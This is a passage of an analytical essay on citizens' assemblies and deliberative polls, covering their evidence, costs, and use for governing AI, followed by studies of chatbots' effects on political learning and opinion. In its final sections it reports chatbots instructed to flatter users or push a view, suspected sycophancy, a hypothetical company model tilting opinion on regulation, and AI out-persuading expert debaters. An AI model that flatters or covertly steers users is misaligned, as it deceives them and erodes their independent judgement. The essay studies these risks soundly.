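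In a 2012 experiment published by the Democracy Fund, an American foundation, Oregon voters learned more from the panel's page than from the same amount of official explanation or campaigners' arguments. This suggests that the panel helped voters learn in a way that better writing alone might not have. Officials tend to write neutral, technical descriptions, and campaigners leave out whatever doesn't help them, while the panel had spent days working out what other voters would want to know. People with more faith in ordinary citizens' ability to discuss problems learned modestly more from the page.

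*Beyond Endorsements and Partisan Cues* (Gastil 2014) describes the page as a better kind of information shortcut. Unlike an endorsement, it gives voters facts they can use to reach their own conclusions, even ones that most of the panel would reject.

The experiments overstate what the whole electorate learns, because the researchers gave people the page to read. Gastil and colleagues report that over 40% of Oregon's voters look for it themselves. If 40% read it and their scores rise by 10 percentage points, the average across all voters will rise by 4 points. The 40% figure may also be too high. *The Citizens' Initiative Review*, a set of slides submitted to the state legislature, reports that most voters had heard of the reviews, but the phone surveys behind that finding had response rates of 9% in 2010 and 4% in 2012. People who agree to answer questions about politics are probably more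 likely to read a voters' pamphlet.

### Ireland and the limits of publicity

Ireland's mini-publics had a much larger audience because they dealt with some of the most disputed national political questions. In 2013, a Constitutional Convention of 66 citizens, 33 politicians and a chair recommended same-sex marriage, and 62% of voters approved it in 2015. In the later Citizens' Assembly, 64% of members supported allowing abortion for any reason, at least in early pregnancy. In 2018, 66% of voters removed the constitutional ban on abortion.

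The assembly and the public may have voted similarly because the assembly was a good sample of people who already wanted change, though the similarity is often taken as a sign that voters had learned from the assembly. Other votes show that the public did not automatically follow such bodies. On the same day as the marriage vote, 73% of voters rejected a proposal to let people stand for president at 21, which the Convention had narrowly supported. In March 2024, voters rejected two amendments on family and care by large majorities, after another assembly had examined the subject and the government had changed the assembly's wording.

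None of these results measures what voters understood. A survey comparing voters who had heard of an assembly with those who had not would not by itself show whether the assembly informed them, because people who follow politics closely are more likely both to have heard of it and to know what an amendment would do. Oregon's experiments avoid this problem by randomly assigning some people to read the panel's page.

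People can also know that a mini-public exists without learning from it. In Brussels, many residents who had heard of a citizens' panel on transport paid no further attention to it and knew little about how it worked or what it concluded. In Tanzania, Sandefur and colleagues studied about 300 people whose neighbours had watched the video or deliberated. These people knew no more about the gas than people in villages where nobody had done either, and their opinions had not changed.

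Participants sometimes talk to others about what they have heard. Lazer and colleagues reported in *Expanding the Conversation* (2015) that after randomly chosen Americans attended an online session with their senator, they discussed its subject much more with people they knew. This does not necessarily mean that those people learned anything. A conversation might pass on one memorable fact, such as the share of benefit cuts that were wrong, but probably not two days of evidence.

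Hearing only a mini-public's conclusion can influence people. In *Can Deliberative Minipublics Influence Public Opinion?* (2018), Sean Ingham and Ines Levin told some survey respondents what a mini-public had decided, and their opinions moved closer to those of its members. Respondents may have relied on the conclusion as a shortcut, much as they would on an endorsement. Shelley Boulianne's survey experiments in *Mini-publics and Public Opinion* (2018) suggest that mini-publics can also increase political support among people who did not take part. Neither result shows that the public understood the issue better, and a government could use both effects to win acceptance for a badly run panel.

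### Who comes, who talks and who chooses the question

Most people who receive an invitation to a mini-public decline it, and those who accept may be unusually interested in politics or have more free time. In New Haven, 133 of the 1,032 people interviewed took part, or about 13%. Organisers can correct for differences in age or education, but not easily for curiosity. A measure that works well for curious people may teach other voters much less.

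In Tanzania, by contrast, 370 of the 401 people invited to Dar es Salaam from a national sample attended (92%). To achieve this, the researchers had to pay for travel and accommodation and visit everyone in person beforehand. They also counted the 31 people who stayed away in the deliberation group's results, because leaving them out would have meant comparing willing participants with a mixture of willing and unwilling people. The gains therefore can't be explained by who chose to attend.

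Critics also worry that confident speakers will dominate. Lupia and Anne Norton warn that "inequality is always in the room", because people with more education or status may find it easier to persuade others. In São Tomé and Príncipe, an earlier set of meetings about oil money largely reflected the views of the discussion leaders.

Sandefur and colleagues looked for both problems. They had assigned people to groups at random, so some groups happened to include men, or richer or better-educated people, who favoured a particular policy. If these members dominated, the others in their groups should have moved towards that policy, but there was no sign that they did. The moderators' opinions made no detectable difference either. However, the estimates are imprecise. On cash payments, for example, members could have moved up to about a third of the way towards the men's average view without the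 study detecting it.

Stronger evidence comes from *Deliberative Distortions*, which examined how opinions changed across 2,601 combinations of groups and issues in 21 Deliberative Polls. It found no regular or strong tendency for groups to adopt the views of their more advantaged members, become more extreme, or converge on the same view. Moderators who invite quiet people to speak probably help prevent these effects, and so do secret questionnaires, because nobody has to defend a change of mind in front of the group. Citizens' assemblies that vote on joint recommendations offer less of this protection.

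The organisers also have power because they choose the question and the experts. If a welfare agency asked a panel how to explain its automated decisions more clearly, the members might never discuss whether the agency should automate them. Letting opposing sides check the briefing papers makes the answers fairer but may not change the question. In Tanzania, industry, civil society and the three main parties had input into the video's script, while a group of experts and political leaders helped choose the six policy questions.

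Participants don't always follow the experts. Many economists, including those at the International Monetary Fund, have advised countries with new gas or oil to save much of the income. Tanzanian participants wanted to spend it quickly, and two days of discussion did not weaken that preference. They also wanted independent oversight of the revenue, which the government resisted at the time.

A government can also choose which of a panel's ideas to use. In 2015 and 2016, the education minister of Flanders, in Belgium, asked 24 parents to spend three weekends discussing school reform. *Detecting the manipulation of consultative democratic innovations* compared the 148 ideas in their report with the government's earlier plans and with 21 legal documents that followed. The government fully adopted 17 of the 35 ideas that matched what it already wanted (49%), but only 9 of the 86 that were new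 (10%). The minister did not explain why the government ignored the rest.

These figures alone don't prove bad faith, because new ideas may have been harder to carry out. But they show why members of a mini-public also need accountability knowledge. Parents who know how schools work can do little about a minister who ignores their report if they don't know who has to reply and by when. A law could require a public answer to each recommendation, with reasons.

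### The cost, and automated moderators

Mini-publics are expensive for the number of people they reach. The New Haven researchers paid each participant $200, and a national event also has to cover travel, hotels, moderators and experts. Even Oregon's small panels have struggled for money. After the 2012 election, the state's Citizens' Initiative Review Commission had no permanent staff or money from the state's general fund, and relied on a non-profit to raise donations. Under Oregon law (*ORS 250.149*), the commission must check four months before each general election whether it can afford to hold any panels.

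The system also depends on what is on the ballot. From 2010 to 2024, an average of four initiatives qualified for each of Oregon's even-year ballots, according to Ballotpedia (2026), but none qualified for November 2026. To judge how a government runs its benefit system, voters would need a panel that could examine a minister's record as well as proposed laws.

In 2004, Fishkin and the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed Deliberation Day, a national holiday before a presidential election on which the whole country would meet in small groups. In a country with 50 million voters, groups of ten would need five million moderators on the same day. Researchers at Stanford University have therefore built an online platform that works without human moderators. Participants meet by video and join a queue to speak for up to 45 seconds at a time. The software prompts quiet members to speak and intervenes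 when someone is abusive. The group makes some decisions itself, such as whether members have heard both sides of a proposal and are ready to move on.

In September 2021, 962 Americans used the platform to discuss climate and energy in 104 groups. They rated the experience at least as highly as participants in earlier events had rated human moderators. Their opinions changed on 66 of 72 questions, and Republicans and Democrats usually moved in the same direction. These results are good evidence that software can run an orderly discussion, but they don't measure how much people learned.

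Much larger events followed. Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, studied two that Stanford ran with the technology company Meta, one about virtual worlds and another about generative AI. The surveys for the first covered 6,342 people in 32 countries, including a control group. Goyal and colleagues wanted to know whether people had really reconsidered their opinions or had all drifted in the same direction. They used a measure called Kendall's τ, which compares every pair of people before and after:

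τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs.

Suppose three people rate a proposal 2, 5 and 9. If their ratings change to 4, 6 and 8, they have moved closer together but kept the same order, so τ is 1. If the ratings change to 6, 4 and 9, the first two people have swapped places. Two pairs keep their order and one is reversed, so τ is (2 − 1) ÷ 3, or about 0.33. On 97% of the questions in the first event and 93% in the second, τ was lower among people who had deliberated than in the control group, so deliberation did more than move everyone in the same direction.

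Goyal and colleagues also used a language model to analyse 6,232 statements from an earlier event with American students. When speakers gave good reasons for a position, their groups moved further towards it. Arguments that were new to the group did not seem to have the same effect. Better reasoning may have persuaded people, but groups already inclined to change their minds might have discussed the subject more carefully.

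All of this concerns opinions rather than understanding. A person can swap places with her neighbour on an opinion scale because she learned something or because a confident stranger misled her. Organisers could easily add a factual quiz to future events and repeat it a year later. Automation also doesn't reduce the time participants need. Paying 50 million people $200 each would cost $10 billion, and without payment many would probably stay away. The 45-second speaking limit stops anyone from talking too long, but it may not give someone enough time to explain what happened when her benefit was cut.

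### Can a sample stand in for the public?

Even a perfectly representative panel leaves almost everyone out. The philosopher Cristina Lafont asks why people who took no part should accept the panel's conclusions, especially if its members changed their minds and now disagree with those outside it. Fishkin usually answers that the panel shows what the public would think if it had the same information and time. That may be true, but a voter who hasn't had the information can't check whether the panel was right.

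The political scientists Henry Farrell and Hahrie Han object more broadly that democracy depends on lasting groups, such as parties, unions, churches and social movements, more than on samples of citizens who meet once. People in these groups learn by working on a shared problem for years. They also learn to compromise, because they know they will face the same opponents again. On this view, which draws on Dewey, a mini-public takes the conflict out of politics by asking people to set aside their interests.

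Their best example is a dispute over the formula that decides which American patients receive donated kidneys. Doctors and scientists dominated at first, but patients and donors' families gradually gained a say. It took a decade to agree on a new formula that most of them could accept. By then, the people most affected knew a good deal about how the formula worked, whom it favoured and who could change it. It is unusual for people to have all three kinds of understanding.

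But kidney patients had advantages that scattered benefit claimants lack. They knew that the formula existed and that their lives might depend on it, and they could meet in clinics and patients' associations. Selection by lot can bring some claimants into the discussion before they have an organisation. Farrell and Han accept that occasional deliberation can add to ordinary politics, as long as it doesn't replace it. For example, a panel could find out how often an agency wrongly cuts benefits, and a claimants' association could use the finding to press the minister for years after the panel ended.

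## What happened when citizens deliberated about AI?

Universities, companies and governments have held mini-publics about AI. Most organisers recorded how participants' opinions changed, but few tested what participants had learned, so there is better evidence about what they wanted than about what they understood.

### The Norwegian poll

The most carefully controlled of these events took place in Norway in 2022, a few months before the release of ChatGPT. In *Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector*, Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues (2024) asked people to consider three decisions in which the state might use AI: where to settle refugees, which people on sick leave should attend a meeting about returning to work, and which prisoners to release on parole. At the time, officials made all three decisions themselves. For the sick-leave meetings, the welfare agency Nav was exploring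 a model to predict how long each person would be away.

The researchers randomly selected 24,001 people from the national population register, and 207 of them (less than 1%) took part. According to the study's supplement, *Knowledge and Support for Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector* (2024), participants resembled other Norwegians in gender and income, but 61% had higher education, compared with 37% of everyone selected.

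Of the 207 participants, 118 discussed AI and the other 89, a control group, discussed carbon capture. According to Arnesen's *Enhancing public sector AI*, everyone received briefing papers on their own subject, then deliberated online for five hours with an automated moderator. Before and after, they rated their support for each use of AI from 1 (oppose very strongly) to 7 (support very strongly), with 4 as neutral.

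| Average support for using AI in | AI group, before | AI group, after | Control group, before | Control group, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settling refugees | 4.28 | 5.22 | 4.19 | 4.26 |
| Sick-leave meetings | 4.32 | 5.17 | 4.00 | 4.06 |
| Parole | 3.58 | 4.49 | 3.49 | 3.42 |

On parole, support rose by about 0.9 points in the AI group and fell by 0.07 in the control group, so deliberating about AI added about one point. The effect was slightly smaller for the other two uses. The margins of error are wide (for the sick-leave meetings, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 to 1.4 points), but the effects are unlikely to be due to chance alone.

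Participants also felt they knew more. Compared with the control group, their ratings of their own knowledge rose on a five-point scale by about 0.4 points for AI and 0.5 for how Norway currently settles refugees and chooses people for the meetings. Both ratings concern mechanism knowledge, but nobody tested that knowledge, and people's own ratings may exaggerate the gain. Even after five hours, the average participant rated their knowledge of AI slightly below "somewhat good".

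### Better judgement, or a persuasive briefing?

Members of the control group also read a briefing, questioned experts, answered the survey twice and lived through the same news, but their opinions hardly changed. So something specific to the event on AI must have increased support, though the experiment can't show whether it was the briefing, the discussion or the experts' answers. A briefing that made AI sound a little too reliable could have produced the same figures.

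Support also rose by nearly the same amount for all three uses. Before the event, participants rated AI for settling refugees about 0.7 points above AI for parole, and the gap was the same afterwards. A mistaken prediction about sick leave may lead to a pointless meeting, while one about parole can keep somebody in prison. Participants seem to have recognised this difference from the start, since they always ranked parole last. But the event apparently made them warmer towards AI in general, with little sign that they got better at telling good uses from bad ones.

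Arnesen and colleagues regard their result as experimental support for earlier surveys in which people who knew more about AI also supported it more. But the researchers assigned people to an event, not to a level of knowledge, so knowledge may not have caused the increase in support. Participants might have become more supportive because the experts seemed sensible, while the facts they learned made no difference to their opinions.

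The surveys have a similar problem. The research project that ran the poll also surveyed 4,206 Norwegian citizens, 1,898 elected representatives and 2,979 public administrators (fAIrgov, *Er norsk offentlig sektor klar for KI-revolusjonen?*, 2025). Administrators said they knew the most about AI and were the most in favour of using it to place refugees in towns, while citizens said they knew the least and were the most sceptical. Administrators may have learned that AI works well, but it might also reduce their workload, and it is refugees who would have to live in the towns it picks.

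Other research points the opposite way. Tully and her colleagues found that people who knew less about AI were more willing to use it, and British adults who read about a risk of AI in government trusted the government less. What people learn probably matters more than how much they learn. Five hours spent learning how a model could help Nav might reasonably increase support, but the same time spent on an audit that found many errors ought to reduce it. We would have reason to distrust a mini-public that raised support for AI regardless of the evidence.

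### Accuracy or an explanation?

In 2019, Britain's data regulator (the ICO) and health researchers in Manchester used two citizens' juries to find out whether people would accept a less accurate AI system in return for an explanation of its decisions. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (2021), by Sabine van der Veer and colleagues, reports the results. Each jury had 18 members and sat for five days. Jurors considered four cases: diagnosing a stroke, matching donated kidneys to patients, shortlisting job applicants, and deciding whether to offer a minor offender a place on a rehabilitation programme. In each case they chose among three systems, ranging from the most accurate, which gave no explanation, to the least accurate, which gave a full one.

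In the two medical cases, jurors preferred accuracy. In hiring and criminal justice, they valued an explanation at least as much as accuracy. They reasoned that a stroke patient mainly needs the right diagnosis quickly, but a rejected job applicant can use an explanation to do better next time. They also thought explanations would help people find and correct bias.

The juries had no control group, and their votes recorded preferences rather than any of the three kinds of understanding. Still, the jurors reached different conclusions about different uses of AI, for reasons that fit each case, while the Norwegian figures show little sign of people doing this. The task may have helped, since jurors who had to choose between two good things couldn't simply express approval of AI.

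The jurors had to accept, however, that more accurate systems are usually harder to explain. Cynthia Rudin, who favours models simple enough to read directly, disputes this. If she is right about hiring, the jurors were weighing a choice between accuracy and explanation that employers need not make. Thirty-six members of the public could hardly have settled the question in a week, so they depended on the organisers to tell them it was disputed.

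The ICO needed an answer to the question it put to the juries, and it drew on their answer in its 2020 guidance on explaining AI decisions, written with the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI. This does not happen with every panel.

### What governments did with the recommendations

Belgium held a panel on AI in 2024, while it chaired meetings of the EU's member states. Sixty residents chosen by lot met over three weekends between February and April. But the European Parliament approved the AI Act on 13 March, before the panel had finished, so the panelists could hope to influence only how the EU applied the law and what it did next.

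Taiwan's panel had better timing. In March 2024 the digital ministry sent text messages to 200,000 randomly chosen people, and about 450 of them deliberated online about fraud and false information, including fake advertisements made with AI. That July, parliament passed an anti-fraud law that requires large platforms to check who is paying for an advertisement. Audrey Tang, the digital minister when the panel met, credits the panel with preparing the way for the law. But the government was already under pressure to stop online scams, so parliament might have passed a similar law without the panel.

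Public bodies have also held smaller or looser events. The Norwegian Board of Technology's *Citizen Workshop* (2025) brought together 26 citizens to discuss what they expected of AI in public services. In Finland, the public innovation fund Sitra and the company Reaktor ran an online discussion of the same subject that anyone could join. They promised to share the results with decision-makers, according to Sitra's *Summary*. An open discussion is cheap and can reach many more people than a panel, but it isn't a mini-public. If most participants are programmers or claimants with grievances, their views may differ greatly from everyone else's.

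Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes a Deliberative Poll that researchers held in October 2025 to inform Colorado's 2024 AI law, which was still changing. It involved 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67. They discussed AI at work, in healthcare and in housing, consumer rights, and the legal responsibilities of companies that build or use systems that make predictions about people. Such systems are much more like the one that cut the family's benefit than chatbots are. The last topic also requires accountability knowledge, because people can't sensibly divide blame between a landlord and a software company without asking what each controls.

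The Colorado group was too small to detect modest changes. Support for a proposal must differ by about 18 percentage points between the 52 participants and the 67 people who stayed at home before the gap clearly exceeds chance. For the national groups, about 9 points is enough.

Seven months later, Colorado replaced the law. The state legislature's *Summary of Legislation 2026* (Vivek, 2026) mentions that the state first convened several task forces. EPIC notes that the new act removed many of the provisions xAI had challenged in court. A university had organised the deliberation, so legislators were not obliged to respond to the participants or even read their views.

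### When companies ask the questions

Technology companies have paid more attention to mini-publics than most governments have. After its event on virtual worlds, Meta worked with Stanford on another about how AI chatbots should behave, with 1,545 participants in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Navigating the Future of AI*. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024) report in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* that the views of chatbot users and non-users generally became more similar after deliberation. This suggests that some of the original disagreement came from unfamiliarity, but it doesn't prove that participants understood the subject, since both groups had read the same papers.

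*Deliberation and AI Optimism* (Arnesen, Tai and Serban) notes that earlier Deliberative Polls made people more optimistic about AI, but that it is unclear whether some social groups change more than others. This matters because average optimism can rise even if the people with most to lose from an AI system become more worried. Meta later ran two more events on wearable devices that use AI, with 300 Americans and 250 Indians (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *AI Wearables*).

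In November 2025, Meta joined Microsoft, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and the AI company Cohere in a forum on agentic AI. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that 503 people in the United States and India took part. They were comfortable with agents doing low-risk tasks but cautious about medical and financial ones. They became more open to these if there were safeguards, such as requiring the agent to ask before completing a payment. They also wanted agents to ask users about cultural norms instead of guessing, and thought the public needed to understand the technology better. The Lab's account mentions neither a control group nor a test of knowledge, so it is hard to tell how many of these views participants already held before the forum.

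These are sensible preferences, and companies could easily act on them. Critics of company-sponsored deliberation worry more about what the sponsors leave off the agenda. A forum on how agents should behave will produce advice about permissions and privacy. A trade union might have asked whether PayPal should be allowed to replace its customer-service staff with agents, and a competition authority might have asked whether six companies should set the rules together. Academics and non-profit groups, including the Center for Democracy and Technology, checked the forum's briefing papers for balance, which protects participants from slanted material but can't add questions the sponsors left out.

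The organisers are aware of the conflict of interest. *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, which houses the Lab, warns that companies may overlook ordinary people's concerns in pursuit of profit. It addresses this by studying those concerns through a forum run in partnership with one of the companies. Alice Siu, the Lab's associate director, argues in Tech Policy Press' *Let the Public Govern AI* that deliberation can give the public much more influence over technology and that the industry is beginning to embrace it. She may be right that a sponsored forum is better than none. But the Lab needs the companies' cooperation to hold these forums, and a company can drop out when the advice becomes expensive to follow.

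Hélène Landemore, who advised OpenAI on public participation, gives examples of poor follow-up in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*. In 2023 OpenAI chose ten teams from nearly 1,000 applicants to develop ways of consulting the public, but she thinks the programme fell far short of what the company's reach would allow. That year, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, also collected principles for a chatbot from about 1,000 Americans. The model Anthropic trained on them was in some respects less biased than its standard one. But in January 2026 Anthropic published new principles for its models, which Landemore says were again written by a small internal team with advice from a few outside experts.

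Government sponsors also choose questions and ignore answers, as the Flemish minister did with many of the parents' ideas. But voters can remove a minister who does so, while a Meta user in Brazil has no vote on who runs Meta. A company could reduce the problem by letting an independent body set the agenda.

### A global assembly on the pace of AI

The most ambitious proposal would ask citizens how fast companies should develop the most advanced systems, known as frontier AI. *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023) had already called for a global assembly alongside local ones. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower progress, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly agreed. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) argues that such agreement won't stop the race,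 because each company and government fears the others will carry on.

They compare the situation to a "stag hunt", a problem game theorists take from Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, but each can catch a hare alone. They all prefer a share of the stag, and chase hares only when they doubt that the others will stay.

An example with invented numbers shows how fragile this is. Suppose a company gains 4 if every company slows down, 0 if it slows down while a rival races, and 3 if it races, whatever its rivals do. If it puts the probability that all its rivals slow down at p, slowing down is worth 4p on average, so it should slow down only if p is above three-quarters. A company with one rival will slow down if it is 95% confident that the rival will keep its word. With six such rivals, deciding independently, the probability that all of them keep their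 word is 0.95⁶, or about 74%, so the company will race, even though every company would prefer a shared slowdown.

Landemore and Tang conclude that the race could end without a world government if each side could see the others keeping their promises. This requires inspection and a witness everybody believes. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside evaluators close access to their systems, but a rival government has little reason to trust evaluators the companies brought in, who apply limits the companies set. Landemore and Tang think a citizens' assembly could help slow the race if it reflected humanity's diversity and was independent of the companies and national governments.

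Landemore and Tang's argument depends on the payoffs. If a company would gain 5 by racing alone but only 3 by slowing down with the others, it would do best to race even if it were certain that the others would slow down. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and no witness can solve it. Landemore and Tang say frontier AI is different because a short lead is worth little if it ends in a disaster that also ruins the leader. Someone who thinks disaster is unlikely, or the potential gain enormous, will weigh the payoffs differently, so an assembly might reassure only people who already share Landemore and Tang's fears.

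The assembly would also need to be credible in both Beijing and Washington. Even if members were chosen by lot, American officials might doubt that those from China could speak freely, and Chinese officials might distrust whoever wrote the briefing papers.

An assembly on this scale would take time to organise, while AI companies release new models every few months. Deliberation has so far struggled to keep up. Belgium's panel was still meeting when the European Parliament approved the AI Act, Colorado's law lasted seven months after the public discussed it, and the Norwegian study appeared two years after the poll, by which time ChatGPT had changed what most people meant by AI. DemocracyNext's *AI Governance* argues that deliberation might slow decisions just enough to make them legitimate and safer. This is persuasive for a government that can wait, such as one deciding whether to automate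 parole. It is less persuasive when companies are racing each other, because a company that ignores the assembly won't slow down while it deliberates.

In August 2026 Landemore suggested a faster plan with three stages. The first would use AI models to survey hundreds of millions of people about what they wanted from the technology and to draft a statement of principles within months. People from different countries would then discuss the draft in online discussions moderated by AI. Finally, local and national assemblies would send their conclusions to a global assembly, which could amend or replace the earlier versions.

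Only the companies' own platforms could reach so many people that quickly, so the first stage would depend on the firms that the principles are meant to restrain. Landemore admits that people who use these platforms may not represent humanity, and that the models would not summarise their views neutrally. She cites *The Economist*, which compared 25 leading models with a survey of people in 88 countries and found that the models' answers often reflected more extreme values than those of the average person surveyed. She would break the results down by region and use several models to challenge the draft, although a few companies would still control all the models.

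No court could enforce the final document. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which many governments violate but which campaigners have used against them for decades. That is a fair reason to want such a statement, but she thinks AI may transform society within ten years, and influence that takes decades to build would come late. The Citizens' Track on AI is also campaigning to make community assemblies and global deliberation part of existing international talks. In July 2026 it published recommendations for the next United Nations dialogue on governing AI.

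### What participants could judge

In several of these events, people with little technical knowledge distinguished between uses of AI by how a mistake would affect someone. Norwegians were more doubtful about using AI for parole decisions than for a meeting, the British jurors wanted an explanation more when an employer used AI than when it was used to read brain scans, and Americans and Indians hesitated to let an AI agent handle their money. Making these distinctions takes some knowledge of AI's effects and a sense of what matters in life, but hardly any knowledge of how AI works.

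Participants relied on experts for technical facts. After each discussion in Norway, the groups chose questions for the experts, and the most popular went to a panel. People can learn a lot this way, but they can't check the answers. If an expert had overstated how well a model predicts sick leave, the participants would probably have noticed only if another expert objected. So it's important that organisers invite experts who disagree.

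Xiyue (2026) proposes a division of labour along these lines in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*. Assemblies are well suited to deciding what a society values and how much risk it will accept, but badly suited to finding out why a system failed, which requires speed, specialist skills and sometimes information that is dangerous to share. Officials must also handle emergencies, but an assembly can decide beforehand what they may do and when they must switch a system off. Afterwards, citizens can review whether officials followed those rules.

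That last task is the closest to democratic oversight, and the events on AI have hardly tried it. Participants mostly considered proposals and invented cases rather than the record of a system in use. A panel on the family's benefit agency could hear that 1,500 of last year's 10,000 cuts were wrong, that the minister had known since March, and that correcting them by hand would have cost two million. They would be well equipped to judge whether she should have stopped the system, but they could not have discovered the wrongful cuts themselves in three weekends.

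## Can AI assistants help citizens understand and judge?

A mini-public can inform a few hundred people at a time, whereas anyone with a phone can ask a chatbot what a benefit letter means or whether a minister's figures are correct. Many voters already ask chatbots about politics. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,499 British adults just after the July 2024 general election for *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*. About a third of chatbot users had asked one about current affairs or politics in the previous four weeks, or as many as 13% of all eligible voters. Far more people had relied on television (54%), but chatbots have spread a good deal since.

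### What people learn from a chatbot

Most of the researchers worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems for risks. One worked at Anthropic, whose chatbot was among those they tested. In their main experiment, 1,147 people rated how far they agreed, on a scale from 1 to 7, with 16 statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid-19. Half of the statements were true. Participants then researched two of the four subjects with either a chatbot or a search engine, and rated the statements again. The researchers used the other two subjects to estimate how much people's answers would have changed without the research.

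Among chatbot users, agreement with true statements rose by 0.13 points and agreement with false ones fell by 0.18. Among search users, agreement with true statements rose by 0.08 points and agreement with false ones fell by 0.10, with no statistically reliable difference between the groups. Chatbot users finished about two minutes sooner. In another experiment, some of the 1,711 participants used a chatbot instructed to flatter them or push a particular view, but this had no detectable effect on their beliefs.

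These results are reassuring, because many people had feared that chatbots would give voters invented facts. But both groups gained little, and the experiment doesn't prove that chatbots and search engines teach equally well. The researchers had decided in advance to treat a difference of up to 0.05 in their statistical model as negligible, but the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from −0.09 to 0.13. The statements came closest to testing effects knowledge, but they covered public policy in general, not any AI system.

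Taylor and Richey, in *AI chatbots and political learning*, found much the same in two nationally representative American experiments, on crime rates and vaccine safety. People who used ChatGPT learned more than people without any help, and about as much as people who used Google. Melumad and Yun's participants, by contrast, gained shallower knowledge from AI summaries than from web search. The results may differ because Melumad and Yun's participants had to write advice for a friend, which is harder than recognising a true statement.

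Luettgau and colleagues tested participants as soon as they finished researching, before they had time to forget. Contractor and Reyes tested American students again a week later and found that about half of the advantage from using AI had disappeared.

People's own reports of how much they learned are a poor substitute for a test. *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025) describes a chatbot that helps voters compare parties. When asked if they understood the political landscape better, its users typically answered 5 out of 7. Daily users of chatbots had more than twice the odds of reporting a larger gain than people who rarely or never used them. The daily users may have learned more because they knew how to get more out of the conversation, or they may have given higher ratings because they liked chatbots more.

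### Help with letters and forms

Most people who bring politics to a chatbot want practical help more than a briefing on an issue such as immigration. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) analysed real conversations and found that seeking information, writing and processing documents made up 89.5% of users' political messages. People asked about taxes, courts and state services, and wanted help much more often than they wanted to express an opinion.

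A chatbot could therefore be most useful for accountability knowledge. The mother whose benefit fell from 900 to 600 could photograph the letter and ask which income figure the agency used, who hears appeals and what the deadline is. A good answer might help her realise that her husband's back pay caused the cut, but if the chatbot got the deadline wrong, she could miss her chance to appeal and lose 300 a month.

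The experiments on political facts don't show how often chatbots get such things right. A welfare agency could find out by giving a chatbot to a random half of a group of volunteers, much as it could test its letters. The volunteers would need letters with different kinds of mistakes, because a chatbot that explains a correct decision well may also explain a wrong one well.

A chatbot can summarize a long audit for a voter in a few plain sentences and answer questions about it. But if the audited agency has never measured its error rate, the chatbot might give a plausible number instead of saying that the rate is unknown.

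### Do chatbots move people as deliberation does?

Asking an AI assistant for an explanation may also change people's opinions. Harmful influence is hard to identify, because someone who changes her mind after learning how a tax works has done what we hope citizens in a democracy will do. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) proposed using Deliberative Polls as a standard for judging this influence. If informed citizens who have heard both sides tend to move in one direction, a chatbot that moves people the same way is probably less harmful than one that moves them the opposite way.

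The study used 65 proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023, including the weekend in Dallas and Meta's event on chatbots. Each of 4,088 Americans talked to one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Three-quarters discussed one of the polls' topics, for ten minutes on average, while a control group talked about travel. Everyone rated a set of proposals from 0 to 10 before and after the conversation.

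The comparison uses the average change in support for each proposal. Suppose poll participants became 0.8 points more favourable to one proposal and 0.4 points less favourable to another. If people who talk to a model also come to favour the first more and the second less, the patterns match, even if their views shift only half as much.

The patterns matched more closely than chance would explain, both for American political issues and for questions about how chatbots should behave. The control group showed no sign of a match, so the content of the conversations must have mattered. About 44% of people who discussed policy said the chatbot had changed their views. The six models had very similar effects, although people liked some much more than others.

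This is good evidence that popular models were not shifting Americans' opinions in an unusual direction, but weaker evidence that they helped anyone to think. Hewitt and colleagues measured opinions, not any of the three kinds of understanding, and accept that a model may change people's minds in a quite different way from a deliberation. Simply telling people what the poll's participants had concluded might have produced the same pattern, since people often move towards a mini-public's conclusions when they hear them. The models may even have been trained on those conclusions, because the results of the earlier polls were public.

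The standard itself may also be biased. Well-educated Americans write most briefing papers and a good deal of the text that models learn from. If the papers and the training text share a bias, they will match without either being right.

An average over dozens of proposals could also hide a few bad cases. A company could use its model to tilt opinion on how governments should regulate chatbots, leave the model's influence on taxes and voting untouched, and still score well. Hewitt and colleagues therefore recommend checking individually any proposals on which a model and a poll move opinion in opposite directions, especially if the model's direction would profit its maker.

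The chatbots didn't bring Republicans and Democrats closer together. The gap between the average Republican and the average Democrat shrank by 0.31 points in the original polls but stayed about the same after the conversations with AI. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that chatbots agree with their users too readily. At the Dallas hotel, Democrats and Republicans sat at the same table and had to answer each other.

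### How persuasive can AI be?

Models that try to persuade have larger effects than the models in DeliberationBench, which only discussed policy. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared such models with people who persuade professionally or competitively. British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI system that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. The human experts could win prizes of up to £1,000.

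| Who tried to persuade | Average change in opinion, compared with a neutral chat |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI | About 13 points |

The AI systems seem to have won mainly by supplying more material. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI systems to human message length and speed, they made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters.

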